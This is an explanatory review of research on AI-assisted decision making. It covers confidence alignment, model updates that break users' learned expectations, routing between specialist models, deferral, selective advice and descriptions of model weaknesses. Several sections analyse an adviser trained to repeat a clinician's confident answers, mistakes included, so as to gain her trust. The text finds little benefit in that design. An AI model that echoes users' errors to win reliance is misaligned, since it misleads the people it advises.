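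The post-processing result is the cleaner test, because the two groups saw the same kind of cards and only the AI's numbers differed. It shows a small benefit. The 15-point difference is between groups that had seen different evidence, and the study's design could also explain part of it. Samples pulled away from the AI's confidence could mislead people only when the AI pointed to the right colour. If the pile was 40% red and the AI gave 30%, extra red cards might lead someone to guess red, and the AI would correct them. Samples pulled towards the AI's confidence could mislead people when the AI was also wrong. If the pile was 60% red and the AI gave 40%, extra black cards would suggest black, and the AI would confirm the mistake. The better-aligned groups may have gained partly because they and the AI made errors on different piles, which is also the aim of complementary training.

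*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), a preprint of the same study, reports that the best accuracy any monotone rule could reach barely differed between the groups. The accuracy of people's final guesses differed more, so the limit in the theorem explains little of the gap. Some groups may have had more trouble than others working out when to follow the AI.

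### Learning when to follow the AI

In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) ask how quickly a decision maker could find the best rule through practice. They measure regret, the total utility the learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start.

Suppose the person's confidence has four levels and the AI's has ten. That makes 40 pairs, and without alignment the learner may have to find the best decision for each pair separately. Under perfect alignment, a yes never becomes less likely as the AI's confidence rises, so the best rule at each level of the person's confidence is a single cut-off, and the learner has to find only four.

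|H| is the number of levels for the person's confidence, and |B| is the number for the AI's. The researchers prove that, without alignment, for every learner there is some problem on which its regret is at least of order √(|H| × |B| × T). With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps regret to at most order √(|H| × T × log T), which doesn't depend on |B|. If the person's confidence has few enough levels relative to the number of decisions, the bound doesn't depend on |H| either.

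These results assume yes-or-no decisions, an AI that never changes, and a learner who finds out the true outcome whatever they decide. A doctor who withholds a treatment often can't find out whether it would have worked, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues replayed the recorded decisions from the card game and the four earlier tasks to learning algorithms. Algorithms that exploit alignment had lower regret than one that doesn't, except on the income task. They succeeded even with data from the least aligned card-game group, because they only needed a yes to become more likely as the AI's confidence rises within each level of the person's confidence, which is a weaker condition than alignment. The replays support the idea that an orderly AI is easier to learn from, but because the learners were algorithms, they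 don't measure how fast people learn or explain why the card-game groups differed.

### Updates that break what users have learned

What people learn about an AI can also go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make wrong decisions about patients for whom the old advice was sound.

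They call an update compatible with a user's expectations if the new model is right in every case where the user trusted the old one and it was right. Developers usually can't track each user's expectations, so the researchers also define a compatibility score, the share of all cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. If the old model was right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 85, the score can be anywhere from 81% (65 of 80) to 100%.

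They used an online game to test the effect of updates. Players labelled boxes as defective or not. They could accept the recommendation of an AI called Marvin, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern players could learn, such as being wrong on every blue square.

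With these payoffs, a more accurate AI can leave players worse off. A player who knows exactly where Marvin errs earns an average of 3.2 cents per box. Suppose an update fixes every old error and raises accuracy to 85%, but all the new errors fall on boxes she has learned to trust. If she still accepts Marvin's answers only on those boxes, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones in every 100 boxes, and her average falls to 0.2 cents.

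In the experiment, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Players scored higher when the update added no new errors, for example when Marvin went from being wrong on all blue squares to being wrong only on small blue squares. When the update added new errors, players had to relearn the pattern and scored lower than they would have with no update.

Ordinary retraining often produces incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The new models were better at separating the two outcomes, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. The researchers propose adding a penalty to the training loss for errors on cases that the old model got right. A moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could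 reduce performance considerably. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) found that tailoring the training loss to individual users improved this trade-off by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users.

### Agreement or well-fitted confidence

Little of this evidence supports training an AI to give its user's own answers. The boxes in Marvin's game had random labels, so players couldn't form a view for Marvin to agree with. Players benefited from being able to predict Marvin's errors. A complementary AI can offer the same benefit if it consistently makes mistakes on the same kinds of case.

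In the card game, people in the better-aligned groups disagreed with the AI more often after their first guess than people in the least aligned group did, and post-processing also slightly increased disagreement. The melanoma table shows how this can happen. For the patients in the middle of the bottom row, multicalibration correctly lowers the AI's number from 50% to 20%, which contradicts the highly suspicious clinician more sharply.

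The definition of alignment doesn't favour agreement either. A model that copied the clinician's confidence would satisfy it if melanoma became more common as her confidence rose. A model that gave every patient the same number would also satisfy it. Neither would give her new information about a patient. Alignment makes an AI's information easier to use, but developers still have to ensure that the AI has information the person lacks.

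The remaining argument for having the AI agree with a clinician who is sure of her answer is that this preserves the AI's influence and sacrifices little, since she will probably keep that answer anyway. None of these experiments tested whether people stop following an AI that contradicts them when they are sure, which is a question for experiments on agreement and trust. Agreement could also make her surer of her mistakes. Even if it earns her trust, that trust is of no use if the model only copies her answers.

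## The case for routing between an agreeing model and a complementing one

Amin and colleagues hope to combine trust with useful advice by routing between two specialists. The clinician gets advice from an aligned specialist when she is confident and from a complementary one when she is unsure. The two look like one adviser to her, so the trust that the aligned specialist earns also benefits the complementary one.

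Most of the argument for this design is mathematical, and some of its steps are much stronger than others.

### How agreement affects reliance

Amin and colleagues keep the threshold rule for confident cases, where the person ignores the advice. In the unsure region, as in the ten-case example earlier, the person adopts the advice with probability

r = 1 − (the AI's rate of disagreement with the person in the confident region)

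A disagreement counts against the AI even if the AI was right. This is plausible if the clinician rarely learns the true diagnosis, because she can then check the AI only against her own confident answers.

The team's loss, here the share of wrong final decisions, follows from these assumptions. If p is the share of cases in the confident region,

team loss = p × (person's error when confident) + (1 − p) × [r × (AI's error when unsure) + (1 − r) × (person's error when unsure)]

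The AI's errors in the confident region matter only through r. Rearranging the terms gives a simpler way to see what the AI adds:

team accuracy = person's accuracy alone + (1 − p) × r × (person's error when unsure − AI's error when unsure)

The AI's contribution is how often the person follows its advice multiplied by how much better the AI's answer is than her own. If either factor is close to zero, the AI hardly helps.

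### A worked example

Suppose the two regions are the same size, and the clinician is wrong on 10% of the cases where she is confident and 45% of those where she is unsure. She scores 72.5% alone. The table shows her score with several invented advisers.

| Adviser | AI's error when she is unsure | Disagreement when she is confident | Reliance r | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 72.5% |
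| Complementary AI | 15% | 40% | 60% | 81.5% |
| Aligned AI | 40% | 5% | 95% | 74.9% |
| Compromise | 25% | 20% | 80% | 80.5% |
| Perfect routing between the complementary and aligned AIs | 15% | 5% | 95% | 86.75% |

The complementary AI is 30 points more accurate than she is on cases where she is unsure, but she follows it only 60% of the time, so it adds 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.30, or nine points. She follows the aligned AI 95% of the time but gains very little, because it is only slightly more accurate than she is. With perfect routing, she follows the complementary AI's advice as often as she follows the aligned AI's, which adds 14.25 points.

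The compromise in the table does worse than the complementary AI, but other compromises might not. A single model with a 17% error rate and a 30% disagreement rate would give the team 82.3% accuracy. Developers train a behaviour-aware AI directly for team accuracy to try to find the best such model, which makes it the strongest alternative to routing. To match the routed pair, it would need both a 15% error rate and a 5% disagreement rate.

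In this model, no adviser can take the team above 95%, because the clinician's confident mistakes make up 5% of all cases and she never changes her mind about them. To reach 95%, an AI would have to be right whenever she is unsure and agree with her whenever she is confident, including when she is wrong. An AI that was right on every case would contradict her confident mistakes. She would then follow it only 90% of the time when unsure, and the team would score 92.75%, less than it would with an AI that repeated her confident mistakes and was right on the other cases.

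That odd result comes from the assumed link between disagreement and reliance. Routing's whole advantage over the complementary AI depends on the same link. In the table, the advantage is 5.25 points. If each point of disagreement lowered reliance by only half a point, the advantage would be about 2.6 points. If disagreement had no effect on reliance, the complementary AI and the routed pair would both score 87.5%, and there would be no reason to build the second model.

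Routing also makes the clinician's trust a less reliable sign of how good the advice is. She judges the adviser by its answers on cases where she is confident, but a different model advises her when she is unsure. If that model were wrong half the time on the unsure cases, where she is wrong 45% of the time, routing would still make her follow it more often. The team would score 70.1%, compared with 71.0% if she had seen the complementary model's advice on every case and distrusted it. A developer who uses routing to increase reliance therefore has to check separately that the complementary model is accurate enough to justify it.

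### Agreeing with the person and being right

To connect reliance with ordinary model training, Amin and colleagues relate the AI's disagreement with the person to its error rate. Let a be the person's accuracy in the confident region and L the AI's error rate there. For a yes-or-no question,

disagreement = a·L + (1 − a)(1 − L)

The first term covers the cases where the person is right, so the AI disagrees only if it is wrong. The second covers the cases where the person is wrong, and because there are only two possible answers, the AI then disagrees only if it is right. If the clinician is 90% accurate, disagreement is 0.10 + 0.80·L, so each extra percentage point of AI error adds 0.8 points of disagreement. In general it adds k = 2a − 1 points, where k ranges from 0 for a person who guesses to 1 for a person who never errs.

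The formula assumes that, once the true answer is known, the person's mistakes don't help predict the AI's. Amin and colleagues consider this plausible because confident cases tend to be easy, and people's mistakes on them tend to be rare and random. The formula doesn't hold when there are more than two possible answers, because the clinician and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. The dermatology website has seven diagnoses, so a developer would also need to know which wrong answers the clinician and the AI each tend to give.

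If the formula holds and the person does better than chance, the model that disagrees with her least is also the most accurate one. Training for agreement and training for accuracy then have the same goal in the confident region. The remaining conflict is between accuracy on one set of cases and accuracy on another, which is milder than a conflict between pleasing the person and telling her the truth.

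The formula does not hold for an AI that copies the person's answers, including the mistakes. For a clinician who is 90% accurate, the formula gives a disagreement rate of at least 10%, but the aligned AI in the worked example disagrees with her on only 5% of confident cases. This is possible only if the AI shares at least half of her mistakes. A model trained on her answers could learn those mistakes if they follow a pattern, for example if she regularly takes one kind of melanoma for a mole.

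Training a specialist to share her mistakes brings little benefit, even under the theory's assumptions. Suppose the router instead showed her a specialist that was always right in the confident region. It would disagree with her on 10% of the cases there. If she rejected every correction, the team would score 86.0%, compared with 86.75% when the specialist agrees with her. Accepting just 15% of the corrections would make up the difference. Training the first specialist to agree with her rather than to predict the true answers therefore makes sense only if she almost never reconsiders a confident answer, or if her answers are much easier to collect than the true ones.

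### The trade-off inside a single model

Amin and colleagues next ask what happens when a developer adjusts one model to agree more with the person. They compare two training losses, one for disagreement in the confident region and one for error in the unsure region. Each loss has its own best setting of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer takes a tiny step in the direction that reduces the disagreement loss fastest. The trade-off ratio is the rise in the error loss divided by the fall in the disagreement loss, and the theorem gives it a lower bound:

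ratio ≥ (c / C) × (d₂ / d₁) × (−cos φ)

Here d₁ is the distance from the model's current parameters to the best setting for agreement, and d₂ is the distance to the best setting for accuracy on unsure cases. φ is the angle between the directions in which the two losses rise fastest. If the directions are opposite, −cos φ equals 1. If they are less than 90 degrees apart, the bound is negative and imposes no constraint. The constant c is the smallest curvature of the error loss, and C is the largest curvature of the disagreement loss. Amin and colleagues add a factor of 1/k to account for the link between disagreement and error, which makes the trade-off steeper when the person is less reliable.

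As the model approaches the best setting for agreement, d₁ shrinks towards zero and the bound grows without limit, as long as reducing one loss still increases the other. Even then, combining agreement with accuracy need not greatly worsen performance. For example, suppose a model has a single adjustable number, θ, with a disagreement loss of θ² and an error loss of (1 − θ)². The ratio is then (1 − θ)/θ.

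| θ | Disagreement loss | Error loss | Trade-off ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 99 |

The ratio grows without bound toward the bottom of the table because there is almost no disagreement left to remove. Moving from 0.10 to 0 raises the error loss by only 0.19. The ratio behaves the same way near the optimum of almost any goal when a rival goal has its optimum elsewhere, so this isn't specific to people and AI. At the top of the table, the same mathematics favours compromise, since a developer who starts near the best complementary model can reduce disagreement with very little increase in error loss.

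The theorem establishes that such a model can't reach both optima when they differ, but not how many points of team accuracy a compromise between them loses. The proof also covers only models with well-behaved losses, such as logistic regression, which separates yes from no with a single straight boundary, or neural networks where only the last layer is trained.

### Training the specialists and choosing between them

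Amin and colleagues train both specialists on the same cases but weight the cases differently for each. The weights depend on F(C), the chance that a person with self-confidence C ignores the advice. The complementary specialist learns the true answers, with each case weighted by 1 − F(C), as Mahmood and colleagues derived. The aligned specialist learns the person's own answers, with each case weighted by F(C).

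Suppose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a clinician is 95% sure that a spot is a mole, but a biopsy shows a melanoma. The aligned specialist is trained on this case with the label "mole" and a weight of 0.95, while the complementary specialist is trained on it with the label "melanoma" and a weight of 0.05. The pair therefore learns almost nothing from the biopsy about the clinician's mistake, which in this theory no advice could have prevented.

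Ideally, the router would compare the clinician's self-confidence on each case, before she sees any advice, with the threshold above which she ignores advice. Above the threshold, it would show her the aligned specialist's advice, and otherwise the complementary specialist's. But the developer would have to know both her self-confidence and her threshold, which are hard to measure.

Amin and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut that needs no information about the person at the time of the decision. Both specialists run on every case, and the person sees the answer from the more confident one, or from the aligned specialist if they tie. They expect each specialist to be most confident on the kind of case it was built for. If the aligned specialist is 95% confident and the complementary one 70%, the clinician is probably sure of her own judgment about the spot.

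However, the two percentages measure different things. The aligned specialist's confidence is its estimated chance of matching the person's answer, while the complementary specialist's confidence is its estimated chance of being right. For example, most clinicians might hesitantly call an unusual melanoma a mole. The aligned specialist could be 90% confident, and correct, that a clinician will say "mole", while the complementary specialist is 70% confident of melanoma. The router would go with the higher percentage and show the clinician "mole", repeating her weak guess when she was open to advice.

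In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) study cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and a rule decides whether to call a more expensive one. They prove that, if running costs don't matter, choosing between two fixed models is most accurate when each case goes to the model more likely to be right on it. Comparing the models' reported confidences can substitute for this only if both models estimate the true probabilities well, which the aligned specialist isn't trained to do.

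The shortcut avoids one failure that Jitkrittum and colleagues describe. Many cascades use only the first model's confidence to decide when to pass on a case, so when the second model is a specialist, they send it cases that it handles even worse than the first. A rule that uses information about both models can avoid this. But they also warn that a model's confidence may be misleading on data that differ from its training data. Routing depends on confidence in such cases, because each specialist must have low confidence on cases that carried little weight in its training. One of their remedies is to train a small additional model, on cases with known answers, to predict which of the two models will do better. A developer with records of people's self-confidence could similarly train a router to predict whether the person will be confident.

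### What the near-ideal guarantee assumes

Amin and colleagues prove that the shortcut's team accuracy is at most ε below that of ideal routing, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Their theorem lists three conditions:

- Each specialist's confidence is within ε of its real chance of success, meaning a match with the person's answer for the aligned specialist and a right answer for the complementary one.
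- On every case in the confident region, the aligned specialist is the more confident of the two.
- Whenever the aligned specialist is at least as confident on a case in the unsure region, its chance of being right there is at most ε lower than the complementary specialist's.

The proof treats the two regions separately. In the confident region, the person decides alone under either router, so the final decisions are the same. The aligned specialist is always more confident there, so the person also sees the same advice and develops the same reliance r. In the unsure region, the shortcut can differ from ideal routing only by showing the aligned specialist, and the last condition limits the harm to ε per case.

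In the worked example, an ε of five points could lower team accuracy by at most 2.4 points, because only half the cases are in the unsure region and the clinician takes the advice on 95% of those. The shortcut can even beat ideal routing, because ideal routing shows the complementary specialist's advice on every unsure case, including any where the aligned specialist is more likely to be right.

The proof doesn't use the calibration condition, as Amin and colleagues note in their appendix. It relies only on the other two conditions, which together come close to assuming that the router makes no serious mistakes. The requirement that the aligned specialist be more confident on every confident case is especially strong. A photograph of a church, for example, is easy for people and probably for both specialists, and the training doesn't guarantee that the aligned specialist will report the higher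 confidence.

A few routing mistakes would do limited harm. Suppose the router shows the wrong specialist on a fifth of the cases in each region, and these cases are typical of their regions. In the worked example, the advice would then disagree with the clinician on 12% of the cases where she is confident and be wrong on 20% of the cases where she is unsure. The team would score 83.5%, two points above the complementary AI alone. The advantage disappears when about a third of the cases are misrouted.

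Good calibration couldn't replace the two conditions. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules for combining the probabilities from two or more perfectly calibrated predictors into one yes-or-no answer. They prove that unless a rule essentially always follows the same predictor, in some situations it does worse than the least accurate one. This applies even to the rule of following the most confident predictor.

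An invented example with 700 patients shows how this happens. Each model gives every patient either an 80% or a 30% chance of melanoma, and the rule uses whichever model's estimate is further from 50%.

| First model | Second model | Patients | Patients with melanoma | Answer of the more confident model | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 400 | 380 | melanoma | 380 |
| 80% | 30% | 100 | 20 | melanoma | 20 |
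| 30% | 80% | 100 | 20 | melanoma | 20 |
| 30% | 30% | 100 | 40 | no melanoma | 60 |

Both models are calibrated. For example, of the 500 patients to whom the first model gives 80%, 400 have melanoma. Each model alone would classify 540 patients correctly, but the rule classifies only 480 correctly. A model's 80% is an average over many patients on whom the two models agree and a few on whom they disagree, and only 20% of those few have melanoma. The rule follows the 80% for those few, so it is wrong about most of them.

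The theorem applies to models that all predict the truth, so it doesn't directly cover a specialist that predicts the person's answer. But it does explain why calibration adds nothing to Amin and colleagues' proof. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires information about how the predictors behave together, such as records of past cases that include all the predictions and the outcome. A developer would need similar records to check the two conditions that matter for the shortcut.

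Peng and colleagues also identify one safe exception. A rule can rely on one predictor by default and switch when another is completely certain, because a calibrated predictor that is completely certain is right, whatever other information is available. Very high confidence isn't enough. A router between specialists that followed this rule would seldom switch.

### How much routing can gain

Amin and colleagues also give a minimum for how much a perfectly routed pair gains over the best single model:

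gain ≥ k·m·p(1 − p)·D² / 2

The gain is a difference in training loss. As before, k is 2a − 1, where a is the person's accuracy in the confident region, and p is the share of cases in that region. D is the distance between the two specialists' parameters. The constant m is a minimum curvature, which means that moving a model a distance x from a region's best parameters raises its prediction loss there by at least m·x²/2.

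The bound holds because a single model has only one set of parameters. If the specialists' parameters are far apart, the single model must be far from at least one of them and so perform worse in that specialist's region. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the regions are equal in size. If 90% of cases are in one region, the single model can stay close to that region's specialist and do badly only on the remaining 10%.

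For the model with one adjustable number, m is 2 and D is 1. If half the cases are in the confident region and the person is always right when confident, the bound is 0.25. The best single model has θ = 0.5 and a loss equal to that bound, while the routed pair has no loss. If 90% of cases are in the confident region, the gain from routing falls to 0.09.

The loss in this theorem is a weighted sum, p × disagreement loss + (1 − p) × error loss, but the team's accuracy depends on the product of reliance and the AI's advantage, so the two can rank advisers differently. If the rates from the worked example are used as the losses, the sum is 0.275 for the complementary AI and 0.225 for both the aligned AI and the compromise. The complementary AI then has the highest loss of the three single models, even though it gives the highest team accuracy. The routed pair is best on both measures, with a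 sum of 0.10.

The bound therefore can't be converted into percentage points of team accuracy. The theorem compares routing with the single model that is best for the weighted sum, which may be a weaker baseline than a behaviour-aware AI trained for the team. Amin and colleagues argue that the bound is still indicative for the team's objective if reliance changes smoothly with the model, and their simulated teams did best with routing. But the theorem doesn't prove that routing beats the best behaviour-aware model.

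### When the router doesn't know the region

In practice, a router will sometimes show the wrong specialist. Amin and colleagues measure its uncertainty by H, the average entropy of its beliefs about which region each case belongs to. H is zero if the router is always certain and log 2, about 0.69, if it is always torn evenly between the two regions. They prove that the share of misrouted cases is at most H/(2 log 2). In the main text, they then multiply the minimum gain by

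1 − H/(2 log 2)

and conclude that the benefit of routing fades gradually as uncertainty grows. But even when the router has no idea which region a case belongs to, this factor is one half. The formula therefore implies that choosing between the specialists by tossing a coin would keep at least half of the minimum gain.

The multiplied version needs an extra condition, which Amin and colleagues give in the appendix. The misrouting penalty, meaning the extra loss if the router got every case wrong, must be smaller than the gain from perfect routing. Under the theorem's assumptions, this condition can't hold when routing gains anything. The developer could always use one of the specialists as the single model, so the gain from perfect routing is at most the extra loss from using the aligned specialist on the unsure cases, and also at most the extra loss from using the complementary specialist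 on the confident ones. The misrouting penalty is the sum of those two losses, so it is at least twice the gain.

In the one-number model with equal regions, perfect routing gains 0.25 and the misrouting penalty is 1. A well-calibrated router that assigns 90% probability to its chosen region in every case misroutes 10% of cases, which reduces the gain to 0.15, whereas the multiplied formula gives at least 0.19. If the router picks at random with equal odds, the pair performs 0.25 worse than the single model.

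For losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the appendix also contains a version that subtracts H/(2 log 2) from the minimum gain instead of multiplying. This version doesn't need the extra condition, but enough uncertainty can reduce the guaranteed gain to zero. The general result from Jitkrittum and colleagues is consistent with this, since choosing the wrong model for a case lowers the chance of being right by the difference between the two models' chances. Routing between specialists that differ a lot can therefore gain the most, and for the same reason each routing mistake does more harm.

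### Whether a single flexible model could do the same

The shortcut uses only the case itself. It runs both specialists on an image and returns one answer. The specialists and router together are therefore a single function from images to answers, which a sufficiently flexible model could also represent. That model would give the clinician the same advice on every case, so the clinician would rely on it just as much and the team would be just as accurate.

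This doesn't contradict the gain bound, which compares the specialists with a single model of the same limited kind. Two logistic regressions with a router can use different boundaries for different cases, while a single logistic regression has only one. A large neural network isn't limited in this way, and its loss doesn't have the bowl shape that the theorem requires. A developer could train one such network on the clinician's answers where she is confident and on the true answers where she is unsure. Whether it would match the routed pair depends on how well training works, which the theory doesn't cover.

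Training was also the original reason for splitting a task between models. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) described a system of several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that decides which expert to use for each case. When one network has to learn several different subtasks, changes that help with one can interfere with another. With separate experts, a mistake mainly changes the expert responsible for it. Amin and colleagues' design descends from this idea, but in the older system all the experts learn the true answers, and the gate learns alongside them how to divide the cases. Amin and colleagues give their two specialists different goals and use an untrained router that divides the cases by the person's confidence.

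The early experiments suggest that separate experts can make learning easier even when a single network could learn the task. On a task with four vowel sounds, Jacobs and colleagues found that single networks and mixtures of experts both got 90% of the test cases right, but the single networks needed about twice as many passes through the training data. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) used ten vowels and found a difference in accuracy as well. With only two sound frequencies as input, the mixtures misclassified 15.1% of vowels from new speakers, and single networks misclassified 23.3%. These networks were tiny by current standards, so the results can't settle how a modern network would compare.

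Nowlan and Hinton also gave some of their gating networks information the experts didn't receive. When the gate's input included whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child, and the range of the speaker's voice, the error rate fell to 6.2%. A single network with all the same information had an error rate of 16.1%, although part of the difference may come from training the mixture in stages, which was hard to do with a single network.

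Ideal routing has a similar advantage over the shortcut because it uses the clinician's self-confidence on the current case. Her self-confidence may reflect the patient's history or her own tiredness, and no model can work it out from the image alone. A single model could also use this information if the developer supplied it as an input, so the benefit would come from knowing more about the person rather than from having two models.

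## The case for adapting how one model gives advice

Another alternative to a router is to keep the most accurate model and change how its answers reach the clinician. The developer can vary which cases the model gives advice on, what the screen shows, or who makes the decision. None of these changes requires a model that copies the clinician's judgement.

### Choosing who decides

Learning to defer uses a rule that gives each case to either the person or the AI, depending on which is more likely to be right. If clinicians get 90% of a certain kind of spot right and the AI gets 80%, the clinician decides those cases without the AI's input. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, describes an early version. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) later studied how to train such a system around an expert, and Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to clinical diagnosis. To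 train the rule, a developer needs records of how well people do on different kinds of cases.

Deferral removes the problem of reliance, because nobody has to accept advice. In the worked example used for routing, if the complementary AI decided every case on which the clinician is unsure and she decided the rest, the team would be right on 87.5% of cases, compared with 86.75% under perfect routing. The team would do better because she could not reject good advice. But the AI would make the final decision on half the cases, which rules out deferral wherever a person has to answer for every decision.

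Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, give a sense of how much accuracy can be lost when a person can overrule an AI. Twenty students each attempted ten puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a grid of figures. They saw the AI's answer and its probability for every option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles, and the students scored 60.5%. The researchers then recalculated the scores as if the AI's answer had been final whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart. Accuracy rose to 69.5%. The share of the AI's right answers that were kept rose from 76% to 95%, while the share of its mistakes that students corrected fell only from 38% to 31%. The researchers applied this rule to answers they had already collected, so a new group of students might not gain as much.

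### Giving advice only when it should help

The person can still make the final decision if the rule controls only whether she sees advice. Noti and Chen (2022) tested such a rule in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Participants estimated the chance that a defendant, if released before trial, would commit another crime or fail to appear in court. After each first estimate, an advising policy determined whether they also saw a risk algorithm's estimate.

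The policy was a separate model, trained on 6,250 estimates by 250 people in an earlier experiment. For each estimate, the researchers recorded whether the algorithm's had been closer than the person's to what the defendant did. The policy learned to predict this from the case and the two estimates.

In the main experiment, 1,096 people each judged 50 defendants. The researchers scored each final estimate as 1 minus its squared distance from the outcome, which was 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table covers cases where participants saw an estimate that differed from their own.

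| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Adopted it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the policy predicted it would help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Whenever it really was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 72% |

The policy showed advice on 37% of cases, and its users did significantly better than people who always saw advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The result in the last row can't be achieved in practice, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance, but it shows how much people could gain from better choices about when to show advice.

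Within the group that saw advice at random, people who happened to get it less often were also more likely to adopt it when they did. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice and begin to discount it. But scarcity alone didn't produce better estimates, since the random group scored lower than the group that always saw advice.

Constant advice also changed people's first estimates. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and people who always saw its advice almost stopped doing so themselves. People who never saw advice estimated zero 10.5% of the time, and those estimates were more accurate than usual. People advised under the learned policy kept this strength and estimated zero 11% of the time.

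The average score doesn't show that the policy's users more often underestimated the risk of defendants who went on to violate their terms. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, they rated 51% of these defendants as low risk, compared with 42% for people who always saw advice. This may be due to how the researchers trained the policy. Only about 30% of defendants in the source data violated their terms, so the lower of two estimates is usually closer to the outcome. A policy trained to predict which estimate will be closer would therefore tend to withhold advice when a person's estimate was low, even when the algorithm's higher estimate was more reasonable.

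*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) presents TeamRules, a system that gives advice only if one of its if-then rules covers the case and the person has at least a 50% chance of accepting the advice. Its training also penalizes every final decision that differs from the person's own answer, because resolving a disagreement takes effort. TeamRules therefore withholds advice that the person would probably ignore, whereas Noti and Chen's policy can challenge a confident person whenever the algorithm is likely to be more accurate.

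Withholding advice where the clinician is confident might also protect trust, since the AI would never contradict her there. If she followed all its advice on the unsure cases, the team would again score 87.5%, and the developer would need only the complementary model. But Amin and colleagues' theory doesn't cover how people treat an adviser that often gives no advice. The clinician might trust it less if she has never seen it get an easy case right. In the worked example, perfect routing does better if she follows the selective adviser less than 95% of the time.

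### Learning what kind of help suits each user

A developer can also choose among several kinds of help. One radiologist may do best with a model's prediction, and another with a senior colleague's opinion. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* that nobody has records of how a new user performs with each kind of help, so their tool, Modiste, learns how the person performs with each while they work.

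Modiste starts by assuming an error rate of 50% for every kind of help. It updates these rates after each answer, in one version by averaging the user's errors on the most similar earlier cases. It then picks the kind of help with the lowest estimated error, after adjusting the estimates so that it also tries the alternatives.

The researchers tested it on 80 people in two tasks. In one, 30 participants classified 100 animal pictures alone, with a model's prediction, or with the consensus of human annotators. The version that compares similar cases led to fewer errors in the last ten pictures than any fixed kind of help. It also did better than a policy based on what had worked for most people in a pilot. But the researchers had degraded certain pictures so that each kind of help worked best on different animals, and only five people used each version. In the other task, 50 people answered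 questions on four subjects, with or without an early OpenAI language model. Most did better with the model overall, and personalised help was no better than always showing them its answers.

Modiste also needs the true answer immediately after every case. A clinician may wait days for a biopsy result, and she may never get one for a spot she decided to leave alone.

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) instead uses data from earlier users. The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help with a task about prescribing exercise, including an explanation without a recommendation and advice that appeared only on request. They then used these records to train an algorithm to choose which help to give, based on factors such as the AI's uncertainty and how much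 the person enjoys thinking hard. They could reward the algorithm for accurate decisions, for how well people later answered questions without help, or for both.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants made more accurate decisions with help chosen for accuracy than with any other kind of support, and achieved complementary team performance. Learning was harder to improve. People learned more from help chosen for learning than from help chosen for accuracy only in the smaller experiment, and only if they were less inclined to enjoy demanding thought.

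*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that developers should train AI for whole sequences of interaction. Help that a person prefers now may lead them to rely too much on the AI later, while an unwelcome clarifying question may improve the work that follows.

### Telling people where the model fails

An adviser doesn't have to change if people know when to doubt it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short statements about a model's accuracy on particular kinds of case, such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". Developers often know about such weaknesses before they can fix them. They can also revise the statements when they update a model, which would help with the broken expectations that Bansal and colleagues studied.

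The experiment involved 225 people and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Each person judged 30 items alone, with a simulated AI, or with the AI and the descriptions. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak group and one of five in another. The descriptions appeared only with items from the weak groups.

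People with both the AI and the descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people without AI on the reviews, and about eight points more accurate on the birds, where they were also more accurate than the AI. Nothing helped significantly on the satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate alone. Adding the descriptions to the AI did not significantly raise people's overall accuracy in any task.

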